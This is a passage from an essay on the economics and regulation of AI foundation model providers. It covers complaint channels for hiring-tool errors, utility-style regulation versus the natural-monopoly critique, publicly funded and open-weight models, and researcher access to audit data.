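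A fuller channel would require the employer to tell applicants which tool assessed them, record the model version and the input, and forward complaints to the vendor. The vendor would pass on to the provider any that seem to concern the underlying model. Bommasani and colleagues warn that harms are difficult to trace because they can come from the original training data, the adaptation or the way people use the system. In some cases, the vendor could settle the question by removing the career gap from the application and running both versions through its own tool and the unadapted model. If the gap lowers the score in both, the provider has reason to investigate. If it lowers the score only in the vendor's tool, the vendor probably introduced the problem.

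Complaints are a biased measure of how common errors are. An applicant who receives only a rejection cannot tell that the model made a mistake, and people with time and legal knowledge are more likely to complain. A provider should therefore use complaints to decide what to test, not to estimate error rates.

### Should providers be regulated like utilities?

A provider can more easily ignore complaints and reports if its customers have nowhere else to go. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), Korinek and Vipra argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards concentration because training a model is expensive, running it is comparatively cheap, and one model serves many industries. They cite estimates of $100 million to train GPT-4 and $630 million for Google's Gemini. They also point out that an error in a widely used model can spread across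 the economy. For example, if a model judged demand by gender stereotypes, many firms could produce too much of some goods and too little of others.

An earlier version of the paper, Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, suggests that governments may need to regulate leading providers much as they regulate public utilities. Regulators would ensure reasonable prices, equal access and disclosure, and set standards for safety, privacy, non-discrimination, reliability and compatibility between systems. On equal access, Korinek and Vipra note that some companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, gained an advantage over their competitors when OpenAI gave them early access to GPT-4.

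The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the comparison with a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If training costs $F$ and each of $Q$ uses costs $v$, one provider spends $F + vQ$ and two spend $2F + vQ$, so the second provider adds $F$. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the importance of this extra cost depends on its size relative to the market. With their rough figures of $1 billion for training and $5 billion for running a model, a second provider would raise total costs from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by 17%. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. A competitor that matched the model two years later would then spend $125 million on training, adding only 2% to total costs.

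Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model outperformed GPT-4. V3 cost just over $5 million to train, while GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. They acknowledge that the $5 million leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible. They also argue that user data no longer gives the leader much of an advantage, because models now improve mainly by training on problems with checkable answers.

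Recent evidence on prices and entry supports them. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, the number of developers of language models rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. But the brief warns of growing risks from concentration elsewhere in the supply chain. In 2023, three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market and Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips. A firm's bill can also rise while prices fall, because AI agents process far more text per task.

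Goldstein and Salib's main worry about utility regulation is that it would slow innovation. A regulator that licensed one provider and set its quality standards would have to predict which line of research would succeed, and even leading experts disagree about that. This is a strong argument against controlling prices or protecting a single supplier, but a much weaker one against rules on disclosure or equal access, which can apply to many competing developers as easily as to one. Competition doesn't make those rules unnecessary, because providers compete to serve the firms that pay them rather than the applicants those firms reject.

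Equal treatment can also make it harder to help the firms that lose most. Korinek and Vipra explain that American utility law requires utilities to charge similar customers the same price for similar services. A provider that wanted to give an orchard a discount to compensate for its larger losses might have to prove that the orchard was not similar to other customers. Korinek and Vipra also argue for acting early, because providers will lobby the regulator harder as more money is at stake.

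### A publicly funded model

A government can also pay for a model whose objective it chooses. Switzerland has done this with Apertus, a language model that two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They published the weights, the code and details of the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecommunications company, offers Apertus to business customers, but this is weak evidence that firms rely on it. A count of the products built on Apertus would be better evidence.

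Goldstein and Salib doubt that state-run models would bring large benefits, because private investment is already enormous and AI researchers are scarce. This objection applies mostly to a public model that tries to match the best commercial ones. A public provider could concentrate on users whom companies have little reason to serve. Suppose a weather station costs $100,000 a year and saves 10,000 smallholders $20 each per year. The savings are twice the cost, but a company that could collect $20 from only a tenth of the smallholders would lose $80,000 a year.

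Mozaffari and colleagues make a similar argument for a Climate Digital Public Infrastructure, a shared open-source system that would keep essential climate information free to use. They note that only 32 countries host the large data centres that AI services need, so many poorer countries depend on models they cannot audit or adapt. The main obstacle, they write, is that many people want forecasts but few want to pay for the observations behind them.

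The infrastructure is only a proposal, but ECMWF's free forecasts already reach users far beyond its member states, such as the farmers in India. Better forecasts may not be the best use of public money, however. Mozaffari and colleagues found almost no rigorous evidence that AI early-warning systems improve health, and suggest that basic public health services may do more for people who lack the means to act on a warning.

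### When providers open their weights

Firms can also get a model without paying for access when a company publishes its weights, but they depend on the company continuing to find this worthwhile. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied why companies do this, using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They estimated that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, companies expect to recover the rest later by learning from what other developers do with the model and using this to improve the next one.

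Jamison and Yu inferred these later benefits rather than observing them directly. They assumed that companies choose the level of openness that pays best over time, so a company that misjudged the market would look as if it expected a large future return. If they are right, a firm that builds on open weights should expect the provider to stop releasing them when it has less to learn. Jamison and Yu cite evidence that the incentive to publish weakens as a company's models approach the frontier.

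Forcing providers to be more open could have unwelcome effects. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a provider, a firm that fine-tunes its model, and a rival provider that arrives in a second period. Openness $\eta$ makes fine-tuning cheaper for the firm but also helps the rival. If the firm earns $\theta$ per unit of use, pays a licence fee $w$ and fine-tunes to quality $Q$, its first-period profit is

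$$(\theta - w)\,Q - \frac{c\,Q^2}{1 + \eta}, \qquad \text{which is highest at} \qquad Q = \frac{(\theta - w)(1 + \eta)}{2c}.$$

By fine-tuning the model, the firm's staff also learn how it behaves, which makes it cheaper to stay with the same provider later. In the second period, if fees and openness are then equal, the firm stays when $kQ$ is larger than $\eta$, where $k$ measures the value of this experience. The following numbers are an illustration, with $\theta = 10$, $c = 2$, $k = 0.24$ and openness limited to 1:

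| | Openness | Fee | Firm's fine-tuning | Provider's revenue | Firm stays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider chooses openness | 0.9 | 2 | 3.8 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Full openness required, same fee | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | No |
| Full openness required, higher fee | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | No |

When the provider can choose how open to be, it charges little now to keep the firm as a customer. If the law requires full openness, the provider will lose the firm to the rival later, so it charges a higher fee while it can. The firm then fine-tunes about a third less in the first period, and its customers get a worse product. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". They also find that the provider can absorb a government subsidy for adoption by raising its fee or becoming less open.

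The trap depends on the provider being able to charge more for a fully open model. If anyone can download the weights and use them under a free licence, the provider has no licence fee to raise. The result is therefore more relevant to rules requiring more disclosure from providers of paid models than it is to free models such as Qwen. Xu and colleagues find that providers are most open when the value of the firm's experience is either low, so that they expect to lose the customer anyway, or very high, so that they can accept helping a rival. They are less open when the value is between these extremes.

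### Do open weights help small firms?

Open weights let a firm train the model on its own costs, which a closed provider may not permit. They can also help speakers of languages that commercial providers neglect, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. But the firm takes on work that a closed provider would do. Jamison and Yu list integration, debugging and maintenance, and conclude that openness could in theory either raise or lower a developer's profit. A firm with two engineers may spend more on upkeep than it saves on the licence fee. It would probably gain more from an open model that another company hosts, especially if several companies compete to host it.

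Errors in open models are also harder to correct. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that once others have built on an open model, its developer cannot make them install a correction. If the provider of a closed model stops it from penalizing career gaps, every employer that uses the current version gets the fix. If the weights are public, each firm has to learn of the new version, install it and repeat its own fine-tuning. Small firms are likely to be the slowest, so their applicants may face the old error for longest. But a firm with its own copy is safe from an update that makes the model worse for its purposes.

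### Keeping several models in use

A free and accurate public model would help many firms, but if it displaced the alternatives, more firms would make the same mistakes. The OECD recommends that governments make it easier to switch between systems and examine mergers and partnerships that could shut out competitors. This keeps more companies in the market, but it may not make judgements more independent, because language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. A regulator concerned about systemic rejection should therefore compare models' errors on the same cases instead of counting providers.

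An employer could also have a different model reassess rejected applicants. Suppose each of two models wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and the employer interviews anyone whom either model accepts. If their errors are independent, only 1% of qualified applicants miss out on an interview. If the second model repeats half of the first one's wrong rejections, 5% do. The employer would also interview more unqualified applicants. If each model accepts 20% of them, independently of the other, the share interviewed rises from 20% to 36%. Since the applicants get most of the benefit, few employers would do this voluntarily for every vacancy. A right to a second assessment on request would cost less, though it would mainly help applicants who knew to ask.

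### Access for researchers

Comparing errors requires data from real decisions, which vendors and employers rarely share. The agreement with pymetrics, which gave the company no veto over the findings, is a useful precedent. But the study found adverse impact, and a vendor facing a lawsuit like Workday's would be reluctant to produce such evidence. If only the most confident vendors volunteer, their results will make the industry look fairer than it is. A legal duty to give qualified researchers access would avoid this, if it also protected applicants' privacy.

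Bommasani and colleagues proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide which researchers could test a model before its full release. If the provider makes this choice, it can favour friendly researchers, and those it selects may keep quiet about problems for fear of losing access. The board would also let outsiders test models whose weights and training data the provider cannot publish.

Early testing has limits, however. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over eight months in 2019, and Bommasani and colleagues note that testing in that time revealed only some of its abilities and weaknesses. No test before release can show which applicants employers will reject. Even the pymetrics records did not contain the employers' final decisions, so researchers would need employers' records as well as the vendor's.
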